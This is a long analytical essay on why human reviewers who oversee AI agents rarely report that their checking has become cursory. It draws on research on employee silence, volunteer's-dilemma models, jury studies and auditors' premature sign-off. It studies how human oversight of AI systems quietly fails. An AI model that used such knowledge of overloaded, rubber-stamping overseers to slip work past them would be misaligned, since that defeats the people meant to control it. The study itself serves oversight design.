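- Whoever helped to create a process will take offence if you suggest changing it.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a clear solution.
- Don't raise it in front of people senior to your boss, because that makes your boss look bad.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of the group by speaking without warning.
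- Speaking up damages your career.

Detert and Edmondson suggest that people learn rules about speaking up early, from parents, teachers and sports coaches, and carry them into work. People can follow these rules without feeling afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the pair as writing that speaking up "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." Someone who feels this way may never check whether their current boss would mind. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes the logic as "safe is better than sorry" and is more surprised that people hold back ideas for improving a work process than that they hold back complaints about harassment or a supervisor's competence.

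These rules complicate the definition of silence as *knowingly* withholding information. The employee knows about the problem and could probably state the rule if asked. But according to Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, the employee often doesn't notice that the rule is steering the decision. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that members of a team or organisation tend to share such rules. The shared rules helped to explain why people kept quiet even after the researchers accounted for how open the managers and the organisation seemed. This suggests that people can learn the rules at work and not only in childhood, but the data couldn't show how the rules develop over time. Organisations might also attract people who already think alike.

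The rule about data and solutions seems particularly bad for capacity reports. A reviewer who suspects that checking no longer works rarely has figures to show it, because reviewers seldom learn which faults they missed. The obvious solutions are more reviewers or fewer changes, and a reviewer can't offer either. A reviewer who follows the rule would therefore wait for proof that only the company could gather, and the company sees no reason to gather it because nobody has reported a problem.

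### Low power and bad news

The interviewees who blamed their silence on low rank may have been right about the cause. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See summarise a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries, all carried out with Caitlin Pan. People who felt they had little power in relation to others at work withheld more, but the effect was much weaker among those who thought their supervisor was open to input. Surveys alone couldn't show whether feeling powerless causes silence or staying silent makes people feel powerless. The experiment makes the first explanation more credible, though a laboratory can't reproduce what an employee stands to lose in a real job.

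In the survey that the World Economic Forum published, people were about as reluctant to confront a colleague who had no power over them as to confront a boss, so power cannot be the whole explanation.

Employees may keep a problem to themselves partly because people generally dislike passing on bad news, even when it isn't about them, because delivering it is uncomfortable. Psychologists have studied this reluctance, which they call the "mum effect", since 1970. Hierarchy appears to make it worse. Milliken and colleagues review several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates passed information upwards but played down the negative parts. Those who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor seemed to do this most, although the evidence on this is inconsistent.

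Softening a report as it moves up can be harder to detect than silence, because senior management has received a report and thinks it has the facts. Without lying, a manager might turn "Nobody opens the test files any more" into "the team is a bit stretched". As an illustration, if each of three layers of management passed on 70% of the seriousness of what it heard, about a third would reach the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

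### The choice as a calculation

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent with the way people weigh up any other action at work, by the consequences they expect. One can write a simple version as an inequality. An employee speaks if

*pB* > *rC* + *k*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking up helps, *B* is the benefit if it does, *r* is the chance of punishment, *C* is the harm the punishment would do, and *k* is the effort of speaking up. The values are the employee's own estimates, and punishment includes a damaged reputation among colleagues.

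Suppose *p* = 0.1, *B* = 100, *r* = 0.2, *C* = 100 and *k* = 5. The expected benefit of speaking is 10 and the expected loss is 20 + 5 = 25, so the employee stays silent. If the company halves the risk of punishment, the expected loss falls to 15, and the employee still says nothing. If it instead raises the chance of being heard from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected benefit rises to 30 while the expected loss stays at 25, so the employee speaks.

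To get the same result from safety alone, the company would have to reduce *r* to below 0.05, a quarter of its starting value. If *p* were below 0.05, the benefit would be smaller than the effort, so even perfect safety would not make speaking up worthwhile.

Different values of *p* and *r* favour different remedies. An employee with *p* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.5 stays silent because the expected loss from reporting is 55 and the expected benefit is 40. Halving the risk is enough to change this, because the expected loss falls to 30. A company can't tell from the inequality whether fear or futility matters more among its staff, but it can see why a measure that works in one team may do nothing in another.

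*B* includes only the part of the company's gain that the employee cares about, so it may be small even if the company would gain enormously from learning that its reviews have stopped working. When everybody on the team knows of the problem, each person may also expect somebody else to report it, which makes any one report seem to matter less.

People depart from the formula in at least two ways. Those who follow an unwritten rule may never weigh the cost against the benefit. Those who weigh them while frightened may overestimate the danger, because, according to research cited by Milliken and colleagues, fearful people more readily recall information that matches their fear. If the true risk in the first example were 0.04 instead of 0.2, the cost would be 9 and the benefit 10, so an employee who knew the true risk would speak up.

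Field evidence fits the idea that people are less likely to act when they expect to suffer for it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports a consistently negative correlation between how much courage people think an act takes and how often it happens. But causation could also run the other way, since an act may look brave partly because hardly anyone does it.

### People who speak up and hold back

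Over a month, an employee can speak up often and still keep many problems to themselves. A reviewer might propose a faster test server and complain about the dashboard's layout, but never mention that the team approves changes without reading them.

For years, many researchers treated silence as a low amount of voice. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) tested this in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* by combining the results of earlier studies, from 162 papers according to Psych Safety's summary of the same title. If voice and silence were opposites, the correlation between them would be close to −1. The average correlation was −0.15, so differences in how much people speak up account for only about 2% (0.15 squared) of the differences in how much they withhold.

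Perceived impact, an employee's sense of being able to make a difference, was more closely related to voice than to silence. The reverse was true of psychological safety, the shared belief that one can speak up or admit error without punishment or humiliation. Sherf and colleagues then found the same pattern in a panel of employees they followed for six months.

Sherf and colleagues' result is compatible with the surveys in which people blame futility more often than fear, because it doesn't show that only safety matters for silence. It compares how strongly safety and impact are each linked to voice and to silence. Impact can be more strongly linked to voice and still have some link to silence. The researchers also didn't change anyone's safety or impact to see what followed. Their panel supports a causal reading better than a single survey would, because it let them check whether the influence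 ran the other way, but something they didn't measure could still explain the links.

When staff give a manager many suggestions, that is no evidence that they are keeping nothing back. A campaign that brings in more ideas may not lead them to report the problems they are withholding.

Morrison took up this result in a 2023 review of 158 papers from leading journals. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Employee Voice and Silence*, researchers can no longer assume that if something leads employees to speak up, its opposite leads them to stay silent. The review also challenged some common assumptions about who keeps quiet. In a study of 33 countries, people in cultures that accept steep hierarchies showed more resigned and more protective silence, but not more fearful silence. Employees with more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas, but became more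 selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony.

Morrison acknowledged that the field's standard questionnaires leave out reports of fraud, harassment and other misconduct, because researchers had tended to equate speaking up with helping the organisation. Scholars of industrial relations complain, and Morrison partly agrees, that researchers in the field study individuals talking to their managers and ignore unions and works councils. Because a capacity report accuses nobody, the existing research covers it better than it covers whistleblowing.

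Newer work has focused on exhaustion. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found that burnout was higher among people who withheld more and spoke up less, with a correlation of 0.36. Knoll reports a study that followed employees over time, in which silence out of fear or resignation led to later emotional exhaustion, and describes the relationship between silence and health as running in both directions. If that also holds for reviewers, overload would make them less likely to send the reports that could relieve it, and the unchanged load would tire them further.

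Two decades of research show little sign of having made workplaces more open. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators that followed up on a well-known 2005 study. Silence among staff still puts patients at risk, and AACN, which represents critical-care nurses, says this silence also limits what hospitals can gain from new technology, including AI.

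### Is silence often just good judgement?

Managers may object that much of this silence helps them, because a team lead who heard every doubt reviewers had would have no time for anything else. Knoll partly agrees, noting that efficient professional decisions require leaving things out and that employees sometimes have good reasons to keep a matter to themselves. The rule about bringing data or a solution might also spare managers many half-formed complaints.

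Much of the evidence does not fit sensible filtering, in which people hold back matters with a small *B* in the inequality. The 34 interviewees thought their issues were important, and they kept quiet mostly because of the reaction they expected, or because they expected none. People who feel less psychologically safe are also more likely to stay silent, although how safe they feel has no obvious connection with whether their information is worth hearing. If employees were filtering only for importance, making them feel safer should not matter much.

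But the interviewers asked people about issues that concerned them, so they would not have heard about the hundreds of trivial things the same people had rightly left unsaid. Nobody has counted what share of all silence is harmless. The objection may well be correct about most of what employees don't say and still be wrong about the part that could hurt the organisation. Silence from futility is harder to classify, because an employee who correctly expects to be ignored is acting sensibly, but the organisation still loses the information.

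Filtering also works badly for problems that are small in each place but large in total. Suppose ten reviewers each skip four files in a day. Each can reasonably think four files are not worth a meeting, so nobody who could act on the problem learns that forty files went unread that day.

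## Why might silence be more likely when the problem is the overseer's own checking?

A reviewer who tells a manager that forty files went unread yesterday is also admitting to leaving four of them unread. In the studies of silence, most of what employees withheld concerned a colleague, a boss or the way the organisation worked. Rubber-stamping is the overseer's own conduct, and other features of the job also discourage overseers from mentioning it. There is little direct evidence that this makes overseers more likely to stay silent, so the case rests largely on inference. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most research on human oversight either tests people on artificial tasks or makes conceptual arguments.

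### Reporting oneself

Unlike a nurse who reports that the ward is short of staff, a code reviewer who reports that nobody opens the test files is describing approvals given by named people. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for a review process run largely by agents, would permanently tie every classification an agent makes to the person who authorised it. This would help a company find out who decided what, but it would also let a manager match a reviewer's admission to a list of that reviewer's decisions.

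Doubtful approvals accumulate every day a reviewer stays silent. If ten reviewers share 1,600 changes a day, each approves 160. A reviewer who speaks up after one day has 160 doubtful approvals to explain, but after twelve working weeks the number is 9,600, and the manager will want to know why the reviewer waited. The personal benefit of speaking up, a manageable workload from then on, is about the same in both cases. Someone who would have spoken up in the first week may therefore decide against it in the tenth, although nobody appears to have tested this on overseers.

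How readily people admit to careless checking may also depend on what they can blame. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only four said they examined a scan less thoroughly when the program had found nothing. The developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed admitted far more often to cutting reviews short. The developers could blame the volume of work, whereas the radiologists would have been admitting that a machine had made them less attentive. Radiologists may also be more careful than developers.

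### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. To save time and money, managers had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves and documenting the tests. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed mainly human error.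 An overseer whose employer tolerates hurried approvals has reason to expect to be blamed in a similar way.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier disasters, applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a harmful drug, the nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

Reviewers may face less blame in law than in the newspapers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves 300 of a loan-servicing agent's proposals a day, including some that freeze customers' accounts. Six hours of reviewing would allow 72 seconds for each. The book argues that the company remains accountable under data protection law, and that approvals at this rate are evidence of a badly designed check. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the company that runs an agent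 and the person who reviews it, so a reviewer deciding whether to report the problem can't count on this argument.

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how the public might judge. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a problem in the chest. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. Penn State reported later research in which jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* puts the number of jurors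 at nearly 300.

These radiologists had overruled the AI, whereas a rubber-stamping reviewer goes along with it. The comparison with the AI's verdict therefore helps explain why people defer to a system more than why they stay silent. (About a third of the 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when overriding the program.) The effect of reading twice is more relevant to silence. If jurors care how thoroughly someone checked, an overseer who writes "I only glanced at these" supplies evidence against themselves.

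### What management may do with the news

Speed targets penalise careful reviewers even before anyone reports a problem. A reviewer who spends 18 minutes on each change finishes 20 in a six-hour day, while a colleague who keeps up with the workload finishes 160. On a chart of completed reviews, the careful reviewer looks eight times slower, and can explain the difference only by saying what the colleague must be leaving out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies drop targets that discourage scrutiny and bar people from overseeing work whose approval benefits them. They also warn that a company could reuse review-quality data in performance evaluations, which gives reviewers a reason not to ask for such measurements.

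If a company believes the report, it may have to slow down. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and, when the work exceeds it, delaying the agents' actions, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. Delays and pauses hold up colleagues' work. A reviewer who reports the problem shortly before a release may become known as the person who held it up. The employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned fear of such a reputation more often than fear of formal punishment. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest deciding in advance which failures would stop a release. The delay would then follow from a rule everyone knew about, and colleagues would have less reason to resent the reviewer.

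Management might also conclude that it doesn't need the reviewer. A hospital that learns its nurses are overstretched is unlikely to try doing without them, but a software company can seriously consider doing without human review. StrongDM already forbids human review, and in Anthropic's test an automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people caught. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a multinational who wants to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. A reviewer on that team who reports that human review catches very little would give the manager an argument for the cut.

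A promise not to punish anyone doesn't remove this fear, because abolishing a check that doesn't work is not a punishment. In the inequality for speaking up, the reviewer's own benefit from being heard becomes negative. A manager's reputation for acting on reports would then make this reviewer *less* likely to speak, though it would encourage people who stay silent because they expect nothing to change. The company may well be right to automate the check, particularly for actions that are easy to reverse, but it may learn about the failure late if it relies only on reports from people who expect to lose their jobs over it.

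Contractors are in an even weaker position because a client can let a contract lapse without giving a reason. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists contractors and users among the people to whom a "human in the loop" shifts liability, so a contractor may face more of the blame with less protection.

### The missing moment

Even a reviewer willing to accept these consequences has to decide when to speak. If the load rises by 10% a week, the time available for each change falls from 18 minutes to about two and a quarter in 22 weeks. The reviewer loses 1.6 minutes per change in the first week and 13 seconds in the last. No single week is much worse than the one before, so the reviewer never has an obvious day to say that proper review has become impossible.

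Reviewers also can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks. They detected defects much more often on some tasks than on others, but their confidence stayed flat. They missed hidden faults because they ran checks that could not reveal them, or sometimes because they misread the results. People in this position have nothing to report as far as they know, so they aren't staying silent in the strict sense. A limit agreed beforehand, as Reid and colleagues propose, would at least give them a number to compare with their workload.

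### When anyone on the team could speak

All ten reviewers may know that their reviews have become cursory, and one report might be enough to inform management. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models such situations mathematically. Each of *n* people decides whether to volunteer, which reduces their own payoff by *c*. If at least one person volunteers, everyone receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody volunteers, nobody receives anything. Each person would rather report the problem than have everyone stay silent, but would most like somebody else to report it.

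Suppose that each person speaks with the same probability *q*. Someone who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people are silent too, which is worth *b*(1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*−1)) on average. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same, and setting them equal gives

(1 − *q*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*

The chance that nobody speaks is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which works out as

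(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If speaking costs half of what each person stands to gain, so that *c*/*b* = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

Adding people makes total silence more likely. The chance that all of one person's colleagues stay silent is *c*/*b*, whatever the size of the team. For the whole team to be silent, that person must stay silent too, and people in larger teams are more likely to. Lowering the cost *c* reduces the chance of total silence far more than shrinking the team does. With ten people and *c*/*b* = 0.1, the chance that nobody speaks is only 8%.

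The formula assumes that everyone would lose the same amount by reporting and gain the same amount if anyone reports. It also assumes that people act only in their own interest, that they decide once, at the same time and without talking to each other, and that a single report always works. Real reviewers can talk, wait, or sign a joint message, and a manager may ignore one complaint but not five. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that the game also has stable solutions in which exactly one person volunteers and the rest rely on them. A team can reach one of these by agreeing on who will report.

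When reviewers have been rubber-stamping, the assumption that everybody benefits from a report may also fail. A reviewer who reveals how the team has been working also reveals that colleagues gave approvals without proper checks. Colleagues who would have welcomed a complaint about the workload may resent this one.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In laboratory games, larger groups have mostly done better than the formula predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. Some people were much more willing to volunteer than others, and a large group is more likely to include such a person.

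Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play a game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Each player received 10 euros if anyone in the group volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. Groups of three had a volunteer 67% of the time when volunteering cost 5 euros and 41% when it cost 8. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one. In the group of 103, where volunteering cost 5 euros, 21% volunteered, about thirty times the predicted rate.

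A field experiment used a task closer to scoring AI output. In *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020) hired nearly 2,800 online workers to rate user comments, including for hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate more, with a bonus for the whole team if anyone agreed. About 54% volunteered, with no detectable difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300, compared with 68% of workers whose bonus depended only on themselves. Being able to rely on others made people less willing to volunteer.

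Volunteering for another batch of comments takes some time but doesn't put anyone's reputation at risk. The closest evidence on speaking up is *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019), which examined what happens when many employees know of the same problem. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarises the survey of 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, and the experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three studies, the more widely colleagues knew of a problem, the less willing each person was to raise it. This held after the researchers accounted for how safe and how useful people thought speaking up would be. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where coworkers got on well with the managers, since each person could then assume that somebody else would mention the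 problem.

Code reviewers also leave things to one another. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a trial at Meta with 12,500 code authors, some of whom had asked a whole team for a review instead of one person. When the system also assigned a named individual, changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers spent no less time on each one. The trial didn't test whether people report that reviews have failed, but naming a person might help with that too.

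These results make the formula a poor guide to whether a large team will stay silent, though they support its premise that people hold back when others could act. One reason for caution is that players in the experiments decided independently, whereas reviewers on one team share a manager and hear the same rumours. If each of ten reviewers independently had a 20% chance of speaking, all ten would stay silent about 11% of the time. If instead all ten would speak in one team out of five and none would in the other four, 80% of teams would stay silent, even though the average reviewer would be just as likely to speak.

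### Reasons to expect overseers to speak

People who take jobs in AI safety may care more about failed checks than most employees care about workflow, and employers may select them for that concern. One determined person can be enough for a team to report the problem. This argument is weaker for contractors and for ordinary users who approve an agent's requests, because nobody chose them for their concern about safety.

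A capacity report also doesn't have to accuse anyone. Management can check the numbers in a statement like "We have 1,600 changes and ten reviewers," and making that statement takes little courage at a company like Anthropic, which has publicly called human review a bottleneck. The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey complained freely about volume, although they were talking to researchers.

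Overload might make overseers feel less responsible for failures, and so less ashamed to admit that they couldn't cope. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with six, four, two or only one action available. People with only one action felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but there was no detectable difference between having two, four or six. An impossible workload may not have the same effect, because the experiment restricted choices rather than time, and an overloaded reviewer can still choose between approving and rejecting. Even if it does, people who feel less responsible may also feel less need to tell anyone.

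Other people may accept the excuse too. AZmed reports that in the study of missed brain bleeds, the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's alerts were false. Evidence of bad working conditions might help an overseer in the same way, and a warning sent before anything goes wrong is more convincing than an explanation afterwards. A self-interested reviewer therefore has good reason to report overload early. But the warning protects them only partly, because if they keep approving after sending it, it is also written evidence that they knew about the overload.

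These arguments are persuasive about complaints of overload, which overseers probably make often. They are much less persuasive about overseers admitting that they have already approved work without reading it, so a manager may hear many complaints about workload without learning about the unread approvals.

### Who will speak and who will stay silent

Of the predictions below, only the one about confidence has evidence from studies of people overseeing AI, and the researchers measured confidence, not reporting. "Analogy" means that the evidence comes from other workers, experimental games, or reviewers doing a different task.

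| Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers whose checking has got worse won't report it unless someone shows them their results | Data on AI overseers, for confidence only (*Looks Fine to Me*) | Reports increase as detection falls, without any feedback |
| A reviewer is less likely to report cursory checking when the whole team knows about it | Analogy (Hussain and colleagues) | Reviewers are as likely to report a problem everyone knows about as one only they know about |
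| Teams report overload sooner when one named person has the duty to do so | Analogy (the code review trial at Meta) | Teams with a shared duty report just as soon |
| Large teams are less likely than small ones to stay completely silent, unless their members share the same fear | Analogy (Goeree and colleagues; Kopányi-Peuker) | Total silence is more common in large teams with independent members |
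| Reviewers report the volume of work more readily than their own unread approvals | Reasoning alone | Managers hear about both equally often |
| Reviewers who say nothing in the first weeks of overload become less likely to speak as time passes | Reasoning alone | First reports become more frequent over time, with no incident to prompt them |
| Reviewers whom a company could replace with software speak less than those whose role the law requires | Reasoning alone | Both groups report failed checks at similar rates |
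| Contractors speak less than employees who do the same checking | Reasoning alone | Contractors report as often at the same workload |
| Reviewers with speed targets speak less than those whose employer rewards finding faults | Reasoning alone | Changing the targets leaves reporting unchanged |

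## What have auditors and other professional checkers done when they could not keep up?

Financial auditors face a version of this problem. Their firm gives them a fixed number of hours to check a client's accounts and has them sign for each check they complete. Since the early 1980s, researchers have asked them what they do when the hours run out. Many say they hide the shortage, either by signing for work they haven't done or by doing the work without recording the time.

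### Two ways to hide a shortage of time

Before an audit begins, a manager or partner approves a time budget and a work programme, which lists the tests staff must perform. Pierce and Sweeney (2003), in *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls*, explain that a firm can control the cost of an audit much more easily than its quality, because it can count hours but has no good measure of how well staff checked.

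Audit staff who can't finish the tests within the budgeted hours can ask for more time, ask to drop some tests, or run over and record the extra hours. Premature sign-off, which means recording a check as complete when it was not fully done, lets them avoid raising the problem. Researchers usually count a sign-off as premature only if no other test covers the gap and the auditor doesn't note the omission. An auditor who signs for a test instead of writing "not done, no time" beside it is withholding a report that there was too much work to finish.

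Auditors under-report their hours when they charge less time to a job than they spent on it. They either work in their own time without recording it, or book the hours to another client or to a code that no client pays for. The client still gets a proper audit, but the firm doesn't learn that the budget was too small.

### What auditors admit to

*Auditor time budget pressure* (Otley and Pierce, 1996) found that both kinds of behaviour became much more frequent as auditors saw their budgets as closer to unattainable. A companion paper, *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, describes a postal survey of all audit seniors in three of the six largest firms in Ireland. In 1999 Pierce and Sweeney put many of the same questions to second- and third-year auditors at four of the five largest firms there. They sent 316 anonymous questionnaires and got 130 usable replies (41%).

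The table compares these results with those of an earlier survey by Kelley and Seiler (1982). It shows the share of auditors who at least sometimes responded to a tight budget in each way.

| Response to a tight budget | Kelley and Seiler | Otley and Pierce | Pierce and Sweeney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work harder and record all the time | 90% | 75% | 93% |
| Ask for a bigger budget and get it | 57% | 36% | 33% |
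| Work unrecorded in their own time | 33% | 54% | 37% |
| Move hours to a non-chargeable code | 19% | 40% | 25% |
| Reduce the quality of the work | 10% | 36% | 19% |

About a third of the Irish auditors at least sometimes asked for more hours and got them. The question didn't cover refused requests, so the survey doesn't show how often managers said no.

When Pierce and Sweeney asked directly about premature sign-off, 72% of respondents said they had done it, though two thirds of those said they did it rarely. Otley and Pierce had earlier found a rate of 60%. Researchers who asked the same question elsewhere found much lower rates: 25% of auditors admitted to it in an American study and 8% in a French one. The rate evidently depends heavily on local habits, so we should not expect a single rate to hold for AI reviewers.

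People also tend to understate their own misconduct. In the 1999 survey, 24% said they signed off prematurely at least sometimes, but 60% said auditors in general did. The second figure may be more accurate, or respondents may have overestimated how often other auditors did it.

Hiding hours and skipping tests seem to be separate habits, since the correlation between them among these auditors was only 0.07. Shapeero, Chye Koh and Killough (2003), in *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting*, found that accountants who expected a reward were more likely to under-report their hours but no more likely to sign off prematurely. They suggest that accountants see hiding hours as the less serious ethical issue. That is understandable, since someone who works late without pay seems to be making a sacrifice for the firm.

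The most recent of these surveys, *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022), covers the four largest firms in the United Kingdom, which audit most of the market. It received 145 usable replies to 167 questionnaires, from trainees up to partners. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). On average, they agreed that auditors facing a tight time budget do chargeable work in their personal time (2.0) and that staff knowingly under-report hours (2.4). They were divided on whether auditors sign off prematurely (3.2) and mostly disagreed that auditors record controls they never performed (3.9).

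These averages measure agreement with statements about auditors in general, so they don't show how many respondents had done any of these things. Experienced auditors disagreed less strongly than trainees with the statement about invented controls (3.7 against 4.2), and Nehme and colleagues conclude that seniors tend to blame juniors. Trainees agreed more strongly than experienced auditors that superiors tell staff to work faster.

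Auditors also choose which tests to skip. In the 1999 survey, 63% said premature sign-off happened at least sometimes when testing a client's internal controls, but only 26% said so about cash. The British respondents tended to agree that it happens mainly in low-risk areas. But internal controls are the client's own safeguards against error and fraud, so an auditor who thinks they are unimportant may be taking a larger risk than they realise.

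Whether auditors cut corners is related to their personality as well as to time pressure. Gundry and Liyanarachchi (2007), in *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, gave auditors in New Zealand several hypothetical cases. Personality was related to both premature sign-off and accepting a client's weak explanation, while time budget pressure was related only to premature sign-off.

### How a budget nobody met becomes next year's budget

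Hidden hours and skipped tests affect more than the current audit, because firms use the recorded hours to plan the next one. The error carries forward in this way:

1. The firm sets a budget that is too small for the work programme.
2. Staff work unrecorded hours, skip tests, or do both.
3. The time sheets show that the team met the budget, and the file shows that it completed every test.
4. The firm takes the recorded hours as the cost of the audit and uses them for the next budget and the next fee.
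5. Next year's team starts with the same shortage, or a larger one if the client has negotiated a discount.

Suppose an audit takes 120 hours to do properly, but the budget is 100. The team works ten hours in the evenings without recording them and signs off on another ten hours of tests that it never performs. The manager sees an audit recorded at exactly 100 hours. If the firm then cuts the budget by five hours a year and the team keeps hiding the shortfall, the figures change as follows.

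| Year | Hours the work needs | Budget | Hours recorded | Hours hidden or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 95 | 95 | 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | 120 | 85 | 85 | 35 |

By the fourth year the team is hiding or skipping 29% of the work, and the firm believes it has become more efficient. An accurate time sheet in the first year would have shown a 20-hour overrun. The partner could then have raised the fee, dropped some tests or accepted a smaller profit.

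The ten unrecorded hours are realistic. In Otley and Pierce's survey, unrecorded time came to 10.9% of the hours auditors charged correctly, and in 1999 it was 5.4%. No comparable figure exists for the hours saved by skipping tests.

Past files also mislead new staff. An auditor who joins in the fourth year finds three years of files in which every test is signed off and every team met its budget. The newcomer naturally concludes that they are slow, and so is more likely to start working in the evenings than to speak up.

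These studies provide evidence for the separate steps, but they did not follow one audit from year to year to see how fast the error grows. According to *Planned audit hours* (2001), practising auditors say they often plan on a "same as last year" basis, and some earlier research found that they stay close to the previous plan. Nehme and colleagues warn that an audit can look profitable even when staff spent too many hours on it, and that this harms the firm's next negotiation with the client.

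Some managers may know that their staff under-report hours. *Audit team time reporting* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Lambert, 2015) describes an experiment in which managers tacitly encouraged under-reporting through their evaluations of seniors when the client was desirable. The managers were also more likely to ask for an under-reporter on a future job. Partners in the same position showed no sign of this. The information can therefore stop with a manager who is one level above the people doing the checking and benefits from the low figure, even though the partners who own the firm would prefer to know.

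Firms might reduce underreporting by asking staff for their total hours instead of a breakdown by task. *Reducing Underreporting by Aggregating Budgeted Time* describes an experiment in which people with an incentive to hide hours reported more accurately when they gave one total, though the total shows less about where the time went.

### When the budget is hopeless

*Auditors' perceptions of time budget pressure, premature sign offs and under-reporting* (Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan, 2006), a study of auditors in Mauritius, found an exception to the general pattern. According to Nehme and colleagues' summary, premature sign-off rose as time budgets tightened but fell again when they were extremely tight.

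Perhaps cheating stops being useful when the overload is extreme. An auditor who is 10% over the time budget can close the gap by signing off a few small tests without doing them, but one who needs twice the budget would have to invent half the file. An overrun that large also reflects badly on whoever set the budget, so the auditor risks less by admitting it. If this explanation is right, open complaints and requests for extra hours should rise under extreme overload as premature sign-off falls.

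The auditors may also have switched to another kind of concealment, working more hours without recording them. In that case the tests would have been done, but management still wouldn't have learned that the budget was impossible.

A third possibility is that the pattern is weak evidence of how tight budgets affect auditors, because how tight a budget feels depends on how much of the work one does. An auditor who skips tests may find the budget manageable, while a colleague who performs every test on the same job finds it impossible. Those who report the tightest budgets would then include many of the most conscientious auditors, who rarely sign off prematurely under any budget. An experiment that assigned budgets at random could rule this out, but a survey of perceived tightness can't.

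The result is also hard to reconcile with the sharp increase Otley and Pierce found as budgets became nearly unattainable. Both can be true if premature sign-off peaks at about the point where a budget becomes impossible and then declines. Only one study has found the decline, so a company would be unwise to assume that its reviewers will become candid once conditions get bad enough.

### What inspectors find

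Regulators who inspect finished audits can find problems without relying on auditors to admit them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%.

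The board chooses many audits to inspect because they look risky, so these rates would be too high for audits in general. The rates also measure faults in the audits, rather than how often auditors didn't say they couldn't keep up. An inspector who finds a missing test usually can't tell whether the auditor ran out of time or misunderstood the standard, or whether anyone warned the manager. If an auditor writes up a test convincingly without performing it, the inspector may find nothing wrong.

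### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether to refuse claims on medical grounds. Many states require a doctor to make that decision. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total.

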